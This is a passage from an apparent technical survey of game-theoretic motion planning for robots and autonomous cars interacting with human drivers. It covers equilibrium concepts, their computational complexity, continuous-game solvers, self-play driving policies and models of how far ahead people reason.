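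### Letting a signal decide

Some weaker kinds of equilibrium are much easier to compute. In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a pair of actions from a distribution that both players know, and shows each player only its own action. Neither player can gain by choosing a different action. A traffic light at the junction could let the robot go half the time and the human the other half. A player with a green light knows that the other has a red one, so going gets 2 and yielding would get −1. A player with a red light gets 0 by yielding and would get −10 by going. Each player expects 1 on average, compared with −0.77 in the mixed equilibrium.

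To find such a device, a computer has to choose four probabilities, one for each cell. Write q(go, yield) for the probability that the robot goes and the human yields, and so on. The robot obeys a signal to go if

3 q(go, yield) ≥ 10 q(go, go)

and a signal to yield if

10 q(yield, go) ≥ 3 q(yield, yield).

The human has two matching conditions. All four conditions are linear, so linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, including the one with the highest total payoff.

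In 2002, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium with at least a given total payoff. A designer who wants an equilibrium that is safe or efficient enough may therefore face a harder problem than finding just any Nash equilibrium, which is in PPAD, partly because such an equilibrium may not exist.

Searching for an equilibrium with a particular property is a different kind of problem when some equilibrium must have that property. Each equilibrium of a typical game has an index of +1 or −1, and the indices add up to +1, so at least one is positive. At the junction, the pure equilibria have index +1 and the mixed one has −1. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) places the search for a positive-index equilibrium in PPADS, a class that contains PPAD and, like PPAD, covers only problems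 that always have a solution.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker still. Each player decides whether to follow the device before hearing its signal, and the only alternative is to ignore the device completely. A player might therefore regret following a particular signal, even though following the device is best on average.

### Games that last many steps

Most interactions on a road last more than one step. In a Markov game, all players see the state, choose actions at the same time, and receive their own rewards before the state changes. Sadigh's game becomes a Markov game if both players know θ_R and θ_H. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a non-stationary policy can also depend on the time step.

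A one-step game is a Markov game with a single state, so finding a stationary Nash equilibrium in a Markov game is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a payoff table. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proved that stationary coarse correlated equilibria are PPAD-hard to find, even with two players, although coarse correlated equilibria are easy to find in one-step games. The proof uses games in which only one player controls each state, so there is nothing to correlate and every coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to a Nash equilibrium.

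*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the difficulty came only from this construction. It studies games in which one player controls every change of state and both players affect the rewards. Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in these games is still PPAD-complete, even with two actions per player. When the equilibrium conditions need to hold only on average over the starting states, rather than in every state, the paper's result for constant accuracy assumes a conjecture called PCP-for-PPAD. OpenAI has since announced a proof of that conjecture, and *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) shows that its versions are equivalent, including the one assumed here.

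Non-stationary coarse correlated equilibria are easy to compute by backward induction, because each state at each step becomes an ordinary payoff table that linear programming can solve. With 1,000 states and 20 steps, this means solving 20,000 small linear programs. A robot in a merge that lasts a few seconds doesn't need a stationary policy, so the hardness result matters mainly for long interactions without a fixed end. If the rewards are hidden, though, backward induction still has the earlier problem that beliefs depend on strategies.

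| Equilibrium | Cost with two players and known rewards | What the robot and the person need |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, one step | PPAD-complete | The same equilibrium in mind |
| Correlated, one step | Polynomial time | A device that sends signals to both |
| Coarse correlated, many steps, stationary | PPAD-complete | A shared random signal and one rule for using it in each state |
| Coarse correlated, many steps, non-stationary | Polynomial time | A shared random signal, a shared count of the steps, and a rule for each step |

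The weaker equilibria are easier to compute because they assume the coordination problem is already solved. Garrido-Merchán notes that the non-stationary correlated equilibria need shared randomness when the players act, not just during computation. At a junction without a traffic light, the robot can toss a coin, but the driver cannot see it. If the robot and the driver each toss their own coin to decide whether to go, they collide a quarter of the time.

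The order of arrival could replace the coin, since both sides can see it. This works only if the driver already believes that whoever arrives first should go. The robot would have to learn that convention from people, because the payoffs do not contain it.

### When each side picks a different equilibrium

Suppose the robot has computed both pure equilibria at the junction and chosen the one in which it goes first, while the driver has chosen the one in which she does. Each plays its part correctly, but they collide and each loses 10. If each had chosen the equilibrium that favours the other, both would wait.

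If the robot and the driver each pick one of the pure equilibria at random, the robot's expected payoff is −2.25. Against the same driver, a robot that always yields has an expected payoff of −0.5. So a robot that computes the equilibria perfectly but picks one at random does worse than a robot that ignores them and always yields.

The payoffs also determine how sure the robot needs to be before it goes. Going is better only if the driver's probability of going is below 3/13, so the robot should be at least 77 percent sure that she will yield. With a worse collision payoff, it would need to be surer.

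Dragan attributes multiple equilibria to differing rewards. Nikolaidis and colleagues expect several even when the rewards are identical, and they are right that several can exist. Two people carrying a table out of a room can turn it clockwise or anticlockwise, and both ways are equilibria even if they care only about getting out. Players with directly opposed interests have no problem choosing among equilibria, because in a zero-sum game each player can follow its part of any equilibrium without doing worse.

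The problem arises because each player needs to match the other's choice, and differing interests make it harder to resolve. The table carriers would gladly follow anyone's suggestion, and if one direction were quicker, both would prefer it. At the junction, each side prefers the equilibrium in which it goes first, so a driver who says she is going may be bluffing.

Game theorists have proposed general rules for selecting an equilibrium, but none is universally accepted, as *General Social Agents* (2025) notes. The paper predicts how people and AI agents play unfamiliar games, using a modified version of a selection procedure by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, restricted to equilibria in which all players use the same strategy. At the junction, that restriction leaves only the mixed equilibrium, where both cars usually wait and sometimes crash. Assuming that the robot leads and the person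 follows also avoids the choice.

### Inferring the equilibrium from behaviour

A robot can also try to work out which equilibrium a person is playing by watching what she does. Bansal and colleagues tested this on their pick-and-place task, in which two simulated arms on a table each move an object to its own destination. Their planner, Bayes-Nash, works as follows:

1. It samples seven trajectories for each arm and adds the option of standing still, which gives an 8 × 8 table.
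2. It simulates all 64 pairs. The cost to each arm is the time it takes, or infinity if the arms collide.
3. It finds the pure equilibria and discards any that are worse for both arms than another equilibrium.
4. It scores the rest by multiplying two probabilities. One comes from a social norm that favours letting the arm with the shortest free path go first. The other comes from the person's behaviour so far, which indicates whether she prefers equilibria that favour her or the robot.
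5. It starts to carry out the robot's part of the highest-scoring equilibrium, and then plans again.

The complexity of finding equilibria hardly matters here, because the table is small and a pure equilibrium always exists if the robot has a route to its goal. In one such equilibrium, the robot takes its shortest path, and the human either takes the shortest path that avoids the robot or stands still.

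The first experiment ran 30 trials with random object locations, pairing the robot with simulated humans who were defensive, selfish or norm-following. The simulator halted the arms just before they hit each other, and these safety stops were counted as collisions. Bayes-Nash had less than half as many collisions as the best competing planner and finished slightly faster. A purely defensive robot was even safer, but the slowest.

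Six people then controlled the human arm with a gamepad. Each did six trials with a defensive robot, six with a selfish one and six with Bayes-Nash, in varying order. The defensive robot took 36.2 percent longer than the selfish one to complete the whole task, while Bayes-Nash was about as fast as the selfish one. But Bayes-Nash had the most safety stops, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They ran no significance tests because there were so few participants. The study therefore cannot show that Bayes-Nash is less safe, but it does not support the safety gain found in simulation.

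Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to avoid the other two robots, whose behaviour was fairly fixed. Safety stops with those robots became less frequent over the trials, but with the Bayes-Nash robot they increased at first and then levelled off. A robot that keeps adjusting to a person is harder for her to predict, so its attempts to infer her equilibrium can make it difficult for her to settle on one. Bansal and colleagues also note that the robot could act faster than the participants.

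Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, applied a similar idea to people and robots crossing an open space. They used a fast approximate solver to look for local equilibria, in which no player can gain by a small change of strategy. The solver can reach different equilibria from different starting strategies, so they ran it from many random ones. The robot treats each result as a hypothesis about what the humans are doing. As it watches them move, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted their positions well, merges duplicates, and follows its own strategy from the most likely one.

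They found two kinds of equilibrium with two players, depending on who passes first, and eight with three players. In two of the eight, everyone circles the centre, either clockwise or anticlockwise. In the other six, the players pass one at a time, with one equilibrium for each possible order.

In 100 simulations with three players, the researchers compared their robot with one that picked a local equilibrium at random. Inferring the equilibrium lowered the average cost for all three players. In a separate test where the robot only watched, it also predicted movements much better in the middle of the ten-second horizon, when the players were deciding who would pass first. The solver took about 50 milliseconds to find an equilibrium from scratch and less than 2 to update one, so after the first step the method ran in real time with 50 hypotheses. With five players and 150 hypotheses, a planning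 step took 3.2 seconds on average, but the robot was supposed to plan every 0.1 seconds.

These tests favoured the method, because the simulated humans always followed a local equilibrium of the game the robot was solving. The robot knew their goals and costs, and the method assumes the humans have already agreed among themselves on an equilibrium. Peters and colleagues left tests with real people for later work.

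Both methods act on the most likely equilibrium, even if the robot is not very sure of it. If the robot at the junction thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the driver will yield, the most likely equilibrium is the one in which the robot goes, but going would give it an average payoff of −2.8, compared with −0.6 for yielding. Peters and colleagues recognise that planning with the whole belief could improve decisions, but they found it difficult to evaluate every possible action against every strategy the others might use.

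A robot can also act to make a person's strategy easier to identify. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot seeker plays hide-and-seek against a robot hider that a person controls. The seeker has a list of strategies the person might be using, and steers her towards places where those strategies would lead to different moves. In the physical version, a researcher controlled the hider for five trials of each of six strategies, and the seeker took about 27 time steps to catch it. The method assumes that the person keeps the same strategy for the whole game. This is less likely to hold at a junction, where she may change her mind when she sees the robot move.

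When rewards are hidden too, a single action can have more than one explanation. A driver who speeds up towards the junction may be in a hurry, or may expect the robot to yield. Bansal and colleagues treat personality as a preference among equilibria, whereas a method by Schwarting and colleagues, which they discuss, makes it part of the person's cost function. If the robot clearly arrives first at the next junction, a driver who follows the convention should yield, but one in a hurry might not. A robot that meets each driver only once has little chance to learn which explanation is right.

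## Why continuous states and actions defeat general methods

A car's position, speed, steering and acceleration can take any value within a range, so the payoff tables of the previous section can only approximate them. The theory of differential games, which run in continuous time, dates from the 1960s, and by 2017 efficient methods existed for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. But a car's dynamics are not linear, its costs are not quadratic, and in Sadigh's game each player's rewards are also hidden from the other. Sadigh wrote in 2017 that no methods were known for the incomplete-information game in continuous spaces, which was fair for this combination but not for all continuous games. By the end of 2019, Sadigh had co-written one partial solution and Dragan had co-written two.

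### Counting the cells of a grid

The textbook way to solve a continuous problem over several steps is to divide every variable into cells and work backwards from the last step. Each car in Sadigh's driving simulator has four state variables: two coordinates, heading and speed. Two cars have eight. With 20 cells per variable, the number of joint states is

20^8 ≈ 2.6 × 10^10.

If each car has 25 actions, such as five steering angles combined with five accelerations, there are 625 pairs of actions. For each time step, the computer has to evaluate

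20^8 × 625 ≈ 1.6 × 10^13

combinations of states and actions. At a billion per second this takes about 4.4 hours, so a ten-step merge would take almost two days.

This grid would still be too coarse for driving. If it covers 100 metres of road, each cell is 5 metres long, about the length of a car, so the grid can't distinguish a small gap from a collision. Halving the cell width in every dimension multiplies the number of states by 256, and adding a third car multiplies it by 160,000.

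So far, each player has known what the other wants. Suppose instead that the driver's parameters θ_H could take any of ten values, and the robot assigns each value a probability rounded to a multiple of 1/20. There are then about ten million possible beliefs the robot could hold, which brings the number of states to about 2.6 × 10^17. Including the driver's belief about the robot could multiply this by another ten million.

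If θ_H is continuous, a belief is a probability curve (or surface), and no finite list of numbers can describe every possible curve, so the space of possible beliefs is infinite-dimensional. Practical methods restrict beliefs to a simple family. For example, a Gaussian belief about five reward weights needs only 20 numbers, five for the averages and 15 for the variances and covariances. But a Gaussian has a single peak, so it cannot represent a belief that a driver is probably either very hurried or very relaxed.

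### A coarse game above a detailed plan

In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2018) kept the grid but made it much smaller. Their planner treats the driver's rewards as known and works on two levels.

The upper level solves a simplified five-second game in half-second steps. On a straight highway, the planner can replace the two cars' positions along the road with the distance between them, and their speeds with the difference in speed. The simplified game also lets a car instantly reach any sideways speed up to a limit, so the planner doesn't need to track headings. If the human stays in her lane, this leaves a grid of 101 × 17 × 43, or 73,831 states. If she may change lanes, the grid is 75 × 12 × 12 × 21, or 226,800 states. Both grids are more than 100,000 times smaller than the eight-variable grid.

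In each step of this game, the car acts first and the human gives a noisily rational response. She sees the car's current action but doesn't know the rest of its plan. Because the car moves first, it only has to find its best action given her likely response, and doesn't have to select an equilibrium. The computer works backwards to find how much every state is worth to each player.

The lower level plans the next half second in five steps, using realistic car dynamics. It adds the rewards for those steps to the upper game's value for the final state. A plan that moves into the right lane may bring little reward within half a second, but the upper game gives it a high value if it leads to overtaking.

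Fisac and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated highway with a simulated human driver. The car's reward included a preference for being ahead of her. With the lower level alone, the car failed to overtake and return to its lane, while the two-level planner succeeded. With the larger grid, the car first drove up close behind the human to press her to change lanes, and planned to overtake on the right if she did not. When the researchers made the driver in the upper game much less predictable, the car stayed behind.

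The longer horizon does not fully explain the improvement. Fisac and colleagues also extended the lower level's horizon to two seconds and started its search from several trajectories. The car still failed to overtake, and the planner could no longer run in real time. They attributed the failure to overtake to the lower level's assumption that the human knows the car's plan seconds in advance.

The grid method finds a global solution to the simplified game, up to the size of the grid cells, but this does not guarantee that real cars will behave well. The researchers computed tables of the upper game's values in advance, and would need more tables for other road situations. They considered only two vehicles because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

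### Games in which every plan invites a better reply

A continuous game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies, and a finer grid would not fix that. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives a simple example. One player chooses x to minimize (x − y)², and the other chooses y to maximize it, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If x is 0.3, the second player's best reply is y = 1. The first player then prefers x = 1, the second switches to y = 0, and they keep switching indefinitely.

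Randomising solves this example. If the second player tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 1, the first can do no better than x = 1/2, and the second can do no better than the coin toss against x = 1/2. In general, though, a mixed strategy in a continuous game is a probability distribution over infinitely many actions.

If the players can't randomise, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a game of this kind has an equilibrium, according to Daskalakis and colleagues. This remains true if an approximate equilibrium is enough. Most practical methods therefore look for a local equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy by at most a distance δ. One always exists if

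δ < √(2ε/L),

where L limits how quickly the slope of the payoff function can change. But finding one is PPAD-complete, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a payoff table.

They also proved a result that doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. If an algorithm can only query the payoff function's value and slope at particular points, finding a local equilibrium can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of variables. For a single decision-maker looking for a local minimum, the number grows only in proportion to L/ε.

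A single decision-maker can make every step an improvement, so the search cannot go round in circles, but with two players, one player's improvement may undo the other's. Suppose the payoff is xy, and the first player chooses x to make it small while the second chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both players repeatedly adjust their choices at the same time by a tenth of the slope, they spiral outwards, and their distance from the equilibrium doubles about every 140 steps. Other methods solve this game easily, but the hardness results show that no method can be fast for every smooth payoff function unless every PPAD problem is easy.

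These results concern zero-sum games, which were the easy case with payoff tables but become hard with continuous actions and arbitrary smooth payoffs. Games with separate rewards include zero-sum games as a special case, so they are at least as hard.

The original proof needed joint constraints, in which the choices open to one player depend on the other's choice. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that such problems can be hard even for payoffs as simple as xy. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved that the general problem is hard even if each player's choices have their own fixed limits. Joint constraints were already realistic for cars, since two cars cannot occupy the same place.

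Driving rewards also have several separate peaks. A car can pass a stopped van on the left or on the right, but a plan halfway between the two would hit the van. A method that improves a plan in small steps will usually stay on the side where it started, even if the other side is better. Settling for the worse side is a much smaller problem than having no method at all, and the worst-case proofs don't rule out algorithms that work well on ordinary roads.

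### Solving a series of easier games

Linear-quadratic games are the main building block of these algorithms. Suppose a robot and a driver each choose a change of speed, a for the robot and b for the driver. The robot wants to match the driver's change, while the driver wants hers to be one unit larger than the robot's. Both also dislike changing speed. Their costs might be

robot: ½a² + (3/2)(a − b)²

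driver: ½b² + ½(b − a − 1)².

The robot's best response is a = ¾b, and the driver's is b = ½(a + 1). These lines cross at a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, which is the only equilibrium. If the game has more steps, a computer can solve the last one first. If the dynamics are linear, each player's remaining cost is again a quadratic function of the state, so the same calculation works one step earlier.

Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, turned this into a method for more realistic dynamics and costs. Dragan was one of the researchers. The method works as follows:

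1. It starts with a guess at every player's strategy and simulates the motion that results.
2. It approximates the dynamics near this motion with linear ones.
3. It approximates each player's costs near this motion with quadratic ones.
4. It solves the resulting linear-quadratic game exactly.
5. It moves the strategies a small way towards this solution and repeats the process until the motion stops changing.

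The steps have to be small because the approximations hold only near the simulated motion. The method often diverged when it moved all the way to the new solution.

The method's computation per time step grows with the cube of both the number of players and the number of state variables. Doubling the number of state variables therefore requires about eight times as much computation, whereas in a grid it would square the number of cells. In a simulated intersection with two cars, a pedestrian and 14 state variables, the method found a solution in under a quarter of a second on a 2017 laptop. In a collision-avoidance test on hardware, replanning took less than 50 milliseconds.

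The method assumes that every player knows all the cost functions and sees the full state, and that dynamics and costs are smooth. Even then, it may not converge. A planner for one agent can check that each iteration lowers the cost, but in a game, a change that lowers one player's cost may raise another's. The solution also depends on the initial guess, as Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found when they simulated three people trying to swap places in a narrow hallway.

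If the method converges, the result is an equilibrium of the last linear-quadratic approximation. The original paper explains that this isn't always a local equilibrium of the original game, because the approximation leaves out some of the ways one player's actions affect another's costs. A follow-up, *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019), nonetheless describes such results as local equilibria of the original game. The difference between the two games can matter for safety. According to *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025), a robot policy that withstands the worst human behaviour in the approximate game may not do so in the real one.

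Iterated best response is an older approach in which the players take turns replanning. Each turn is an ordinary planning problem, but *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* notes that the process often reaches only a local equilibrium or fails to converge.

The iterative linear-quadratic method discourages collisions with a large penalty, so a solution might still violate the safety distance slightly. *ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2019) enforces strict limits. Its solver penalizes each violation and increases the penalty until the trajectories respect the limit. It collects the conditions that must hold at an equilibrium, such as that each player's objective has zero slope where no limit applies, and solves them all together instead of improving one player's plan at a time.

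In simulation, the solver handled a three-vehicle ramp merge reliably and three times faster than a leading alternative. It could replan more than 60 times per second, and in the journal version, Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021) used this fast replanning to merge a car into a gap on a crowded highway.

However, zero slope does not guarantee an equilibrium. In the game with payoff (x − y)², both slopes are zero at x = y = 1/2, but this is the worst choice for the second player, who wants the numbers far apart. A solver of this kind can therefore return trajectories that a player would want to abandon.

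### Adding uncertainty

The solvers described so far assume that the players see every car's exact position. *Stochastic Dynamic Games in Belief Space* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues) drops this assumption by giving the players noisy sensors and Gaussian beliefs about the physical state. A belief about eight variables takes 44 numbers, which the solver treats as a larger state. The solver predicts how actions will change both beliefs and positions, and repeatedly solves quadratic approximations of the game. Its running time is polynomial in the number of agents and linear in the horizon.

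A player can therefore move to a place where its sensors work better, or force an opponent into a place where the opponent's sensors work worse. In simulated races, agents using the method won 44 percent more races than agents that didn't use game theory, and 34 percent more than agents that ignored how beliefs would change. The solver searches only for a local equilibrium, and the agents raced only against other programs.

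This is a different kind of uncertainty from the hidden rewards in Sadigh's game. θ_H can't simply be added to the Gaussian belief as another uncertain variable, because Schwarting and colleagues assume that a robot's belief about another agent is the same as that agent's belief about itself. A driver knows what she wants, so a robot that shared her belief would know it too. They make this assumption to avoid beliefs about beliefs, which quickly become intractable.

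*MPOGames* (Drews et al., 2022) handles uncertainty about which equilibrium the other player has in mind. Unlike the earlier method of Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, it does not simply follow the most likely one.

In an example from So and colleagues, one player wants to end up near −1 or 1, with a slight preference for 1, and a second player wants to end up close to the first. At the ordinary equilibrium, the first moves to about 0.73 and the second follows to about 0.55. But if the first is only noisily rational, it is almost as likely to move toward −1, so the second does better near the middle. A single linear-quadratic approximation misses this because it describes only one of the two destinations.

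MPOGames computes a solution for each possible destination, estimates how likely each one is from the other player's behaviour, and chooses an action that does well on average. In the example, the probabilities start at 52 and 48 percent, and the second player stays in the middle. To keep planning fast, the method plans as if the uncertainty will vanish after the current step, so it gives no value to an action for revealing what the other player intends.

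In tests of MPOGames, pairs of one-tenth-scale cars had to merge into one lane, with ten trials for each pairing. When each car expected the other to go first, both stopped before the merge, and no trial counted as a success. When both expected to go first, they succeeded in only two trials. MPOGames succeeded in every trial, whichever method the other car used. Following the most likely equilibrium also succeeded in every trial, but it made the cars accelerate and brake repeatedly as the most likely equilibrium changed, while cars using MPOGames drove smoothly.

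MPOGames requires the other player's costs and a list of the possible equilibria, which had two entries in these tests. It also assumes that the other player knows which equilibrium is in use and believes the robot knows too. This turns the game into a POMDP for the robot alone.

| Method | What a player may not know | Reported speed | What the solution is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues | The rest of the robot's plan | Real time, with the coarse game solved in advance | Global for the coarse game, local for the detailed plan |
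| Fridovich-Keil and colleagues | Nothing | Under 0.25 seconds for three players | Equilibrium of an approximate game |
| Le Cleac'h and colleagues | Nothing | Over 60 plans per second | Trajectories that satisfy necessary conditions |
| Schwarting and colleagues | The exact physical state | Real time | Local equilibrium with Gaussian beliefs |
| So and colleagues | The equilibrium the other has in mind | Real time on small cars | Approximate best plan against a list of equilibria |

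None of the five hides a player's rewards from the other, as Sadigh's game does.

### Learning to drive by self-play

Another approach is to do most of the computation before the car drives among people. In self-play, copies of a neural network drive all the cars in a simulator. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. As the network improves, the other cars in the simulator also drive better. The network needs no grid, because it can apply what it has learned in one situation to similar ones.

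The best-known example in driving is Gigaflow, from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025). According to *SPACeR* (2025), Gigaflow showed that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving policies. It used no human demonstrations, but *TerraZero* (2026) points out that it used only synthetic maps. Its pedestrians and cyclists also moved by the same equations as its cars. *SHRED* (2026) instead trains the three groups together, giving each its own dynamics, rewards and way of choosing goals.

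These policies can take a car's reward weights as an input, so one network can drive both cautious and aggressive cars. If each car is given only its own weights, training resembles Sadigh's game, because each car must infer the others' weights from their behaviour. Self-play may therefore be closer to the original problem than the solvers are, though it lacks their explicit beliefs.

More training appears to help. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that performance rose in proportion to training experience. Its policies also worked on real-world observations after their perception was adjusted.

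*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reported more mixed results. The researchers trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them in real traffic. The policies negotiated intersections without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane. But they ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. They also did worse than Gigaflow on two standard benchmarks.

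A car trained only by self-play, driving among copies of itself, can learn to rely on cooperation. If every copy brakes when another cuts in, cutting in is safe during training, but a human driver might not brake. Self-play can also settle on a convention that people do not share, such as letting the faster car go first at a junction, and more self-play would only reinforce it.

*SPACeR* calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. To reduce it, the paper adds a reward for acting like a model trained on human driving. Yin et al. (2026), in *Pictura*, also describe human data as a way to keep self-play compatible with human conventions. Such data can help a robot choose the equilibrium that people use.

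Good driving scores do not show that a policy is an equilibrium. To test whether it is one, researchers could freeze the policy in all cars but one and train that car to maximize its own reward against the others. If it did much better than the frozen policy, the policy would not be an equilibrium. If it did not, training might still have missed a better response. Self-play may also never converge, since in a game like rock-paper-scissors each new strategy can beat the last without getting any closer to an equilibrium.

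### The state of the field in 2026

Most of the methods in *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, Peters's doctoral thesis from Delft (2026), rely on smooth costs and dynamics and search for local equilibria. This approach suits driving, but not tasks such as two robots handling an object together, where forces change abruptly on contact. The largest games in the thesis have seven players.

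Peters also combined learning with an explicit game solver for a simulated game of tag, in which players benefit from being unpredictable. A neural network generates a few trajectories for each player, and the solver finds a mixed equilibrium over them. This reduces an infinite set of trajectories to a small payoff table. Two learned trajectories per player led to better play than 20 sampled in advance. Decisions took 2 milliseconds on average, and training took a few minutes of self-play. But an equilibrium over the generated trajectories need not be an equilibrium over all possible trajectories.

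Other planners in the thesis use the other players' behaviour to estimate what they want, and update the game during the interaction. One ran in real time on a mobile robot that interacted with a person. So methods now exist for continuous games in which the robot doesn't know the other player's rewards, at least if it works with an estimate or a short list of possibilities. Contingency games let the robot plan for several possible intentions, but *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters et al., 2023) describes them as approximations to a game that is generally intractable.

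In all of Peters's scenarios, only the robot was uncertain, and the others knew everything about the game. The planners also ignored how the robot's actions would affect what it could learn later. Peters leaves the full partially observable stochastic game, with uncertainty on both sides, to future work. Sadigh's statement therefore still holds for the complete game, although many related problems can now be solved. Leaving out the other side's uncertainty matters at a junction, for example, where a robot that assumes the driver already knows it will yield has no reason to slow down early to let her know.

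## Whether people compute equilibria

Sadigh's other main objection is that people do not solve games in everyday tasks. This objection would remain even if a robot could solve the whole game. As evidence, she cites *What Do You Think I Think You Think?* (2002), in which Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang studied how far ahead students look in a small laboratory game.

### A game with three decisions

The game has four cells, A to D, and each cell contains a payoff for each player. Play starts in A, where the first player can stop or move to B. In B, the second player can stop or move to C. In C, the first player can stop or move to D, where the game ends. Both players receive the payoffs in the cell where play stops. The following payoffs make a typical example:

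| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | First player | Second player | First player | Nobody |
| First player's payoff | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Second player's payoff | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

If play reaches C, the first player will move to D, which gives them 2 instead of 1. A second player who compares B only with the next cell will move to C to get 3 instead of 2. Play then ends in D, and the second player gets 1. Hedden and Zhang called this kind of opponent myopic. A predictive opponent foresees the move to D and stops in B.

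The first player's best opening move therefore depends on the opponent. Stopping in A yields 3, which is better than the 2 that moving to B eventually yields against a myopic opponent, but worse than the 4 that moving yields against a predictive one.

Hedden and Zhang ran two experiments with games of this kind, the first with 70 students. The students took the first player's role, and their opponents followed either the myopic or the predictive rule. In each game, a student predicted what the opponent would do in B and then chose a move. This let Hedden and Zhang distinguish wrong predictions from failures to act on correct ones. A student who stopped in A because they wrongly expected the opponent to move to C still acted sensibly on that prediction. If a student correctly expected the opponent to stop in B but still stopped in A, Hedden and Zhang called it a rationality error.

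At first, students mostly predicted that the opponent would be myopic. Those who faced a predictive opponent revised their predictions as they saw more of its moves.

This supports part of Sadigh's claim. Solving the example takes only three comparisons, one for each decision, working backwards from C. Computational complexity can't explain why people would fail to solve it, yet most did not start by assuming that their opponent had solved it. Some robot planners model people as short-sighted in this way, while others assume that people best-respond to the robot's plan.

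But a student who expects a myopic opponent may still be able to solve the game. If the opponent really is myopic, a student who stops in A gets 3, while one who follows the equilibrium moves to B and gets 2. The experiments therefore measured students' beliefs about a stranger as well as their ability to reason. The students also changed their beliefs when the evidence contradicted them, which tends to bring behaviour closer to equilibrium.

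The game also differs from Sadigh's in that the players take turns, they can see each other's payoffs, and there are only three decisions. A grid of numbers is an unfamiliar way to present a social situation, so some errors may come from reading it. But a driver has to guess the other side's rewards, which should make the reasoning harder.

### Counting steps of reasoning

Economists have studied the same question in a wider range of games. In a level-k model, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about anyone else, usually at random. A level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on. Each player can work out a choice in a few steps, without finding strategies that are best responses to each other.

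Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed what players believe. A player who thinks k steps ahead assumes that the others are a mixture of everyone who thinks fewer steps, and knows the relative sizes of those groups. The share of the population that thinks k steps is

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. This is a Poisson distribution. The players are overconfident, because each ignores the possibility that anyone else thinks as far ahead.

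The difference shows up in a game where everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. In equilibrium everyone picks 0, because any higher average would give people a reason to go lower. With τ = 1.5 and a large group, the two models give these guesses:

| Steps | Share of players | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
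| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |

For example, a two-step thinker in the cognitive hierarchy model believes that 40 percent of the other players guess at random and 60 percent guess 33.3. Their average would be 40, so she picks 26.7. The whole group, including the few players who think further, averages about 33.5, so the winning number is about 22. Someone who computed the equilibrium and picked 0 would lose to anyone who picked 30.

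Camerer and colleagues report that the average in experiments is usually between 20 and 35. They estimated τ for 24 groups that had played this game and found a median of 1.61. In 60 games of other kinds, the median was 1.55, and half the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. They concluded that an average of 1.5 steps would give reliable predictions for many games. In each of the five other data sets they tested, the model fitted substantially better than Nash equilibrium.

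Groups differ widely around the average. In the number game, the estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 3.0 for students at the California Institute of Technology and 3.7 for game theorists. Playing for four dollars instead of one roughly doubled the estimate in a related game, though only 14 people played for the higher stakes. A driver who risks a collision faces much higher stakes than these players did, but has less time to think.

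One result bears directly on games with hidden rewards. Camerer and colleagues estimated that players took less than one step of reasoning on average in games that required them to infer private information from each other's signals. They suggested that these inferences use working memory that players would otherwise need for thinking ahead. However, they mentioned this only briefly, and the data were unpublished.

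The model also applies to the earlier junction example, where going is worthwhile only if the chance that the other car goes is below about 23 percent. A one-step thinker expects the other driver to choose at random, so she yields. A two-step thinker expects 40 percent of drivers to choose at random and 60 percent to yield. She therefore expects only 20 percent to go, so she goes. A three-step thinker expects about 45 percent to go and yields, as does everyone who thinks further.

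Overall, 36 percent of drivers go, compared with 23 percent in the mixed equilibrium. Exactly one car goes in 46 percent of encounters, compared with 36 percent in equilibrium, because drivers who think different numbers of steps sometimes happen to choose opposite actions. But both cars go in 13 percent of encounters, compared with 5 percent in equilibrium.

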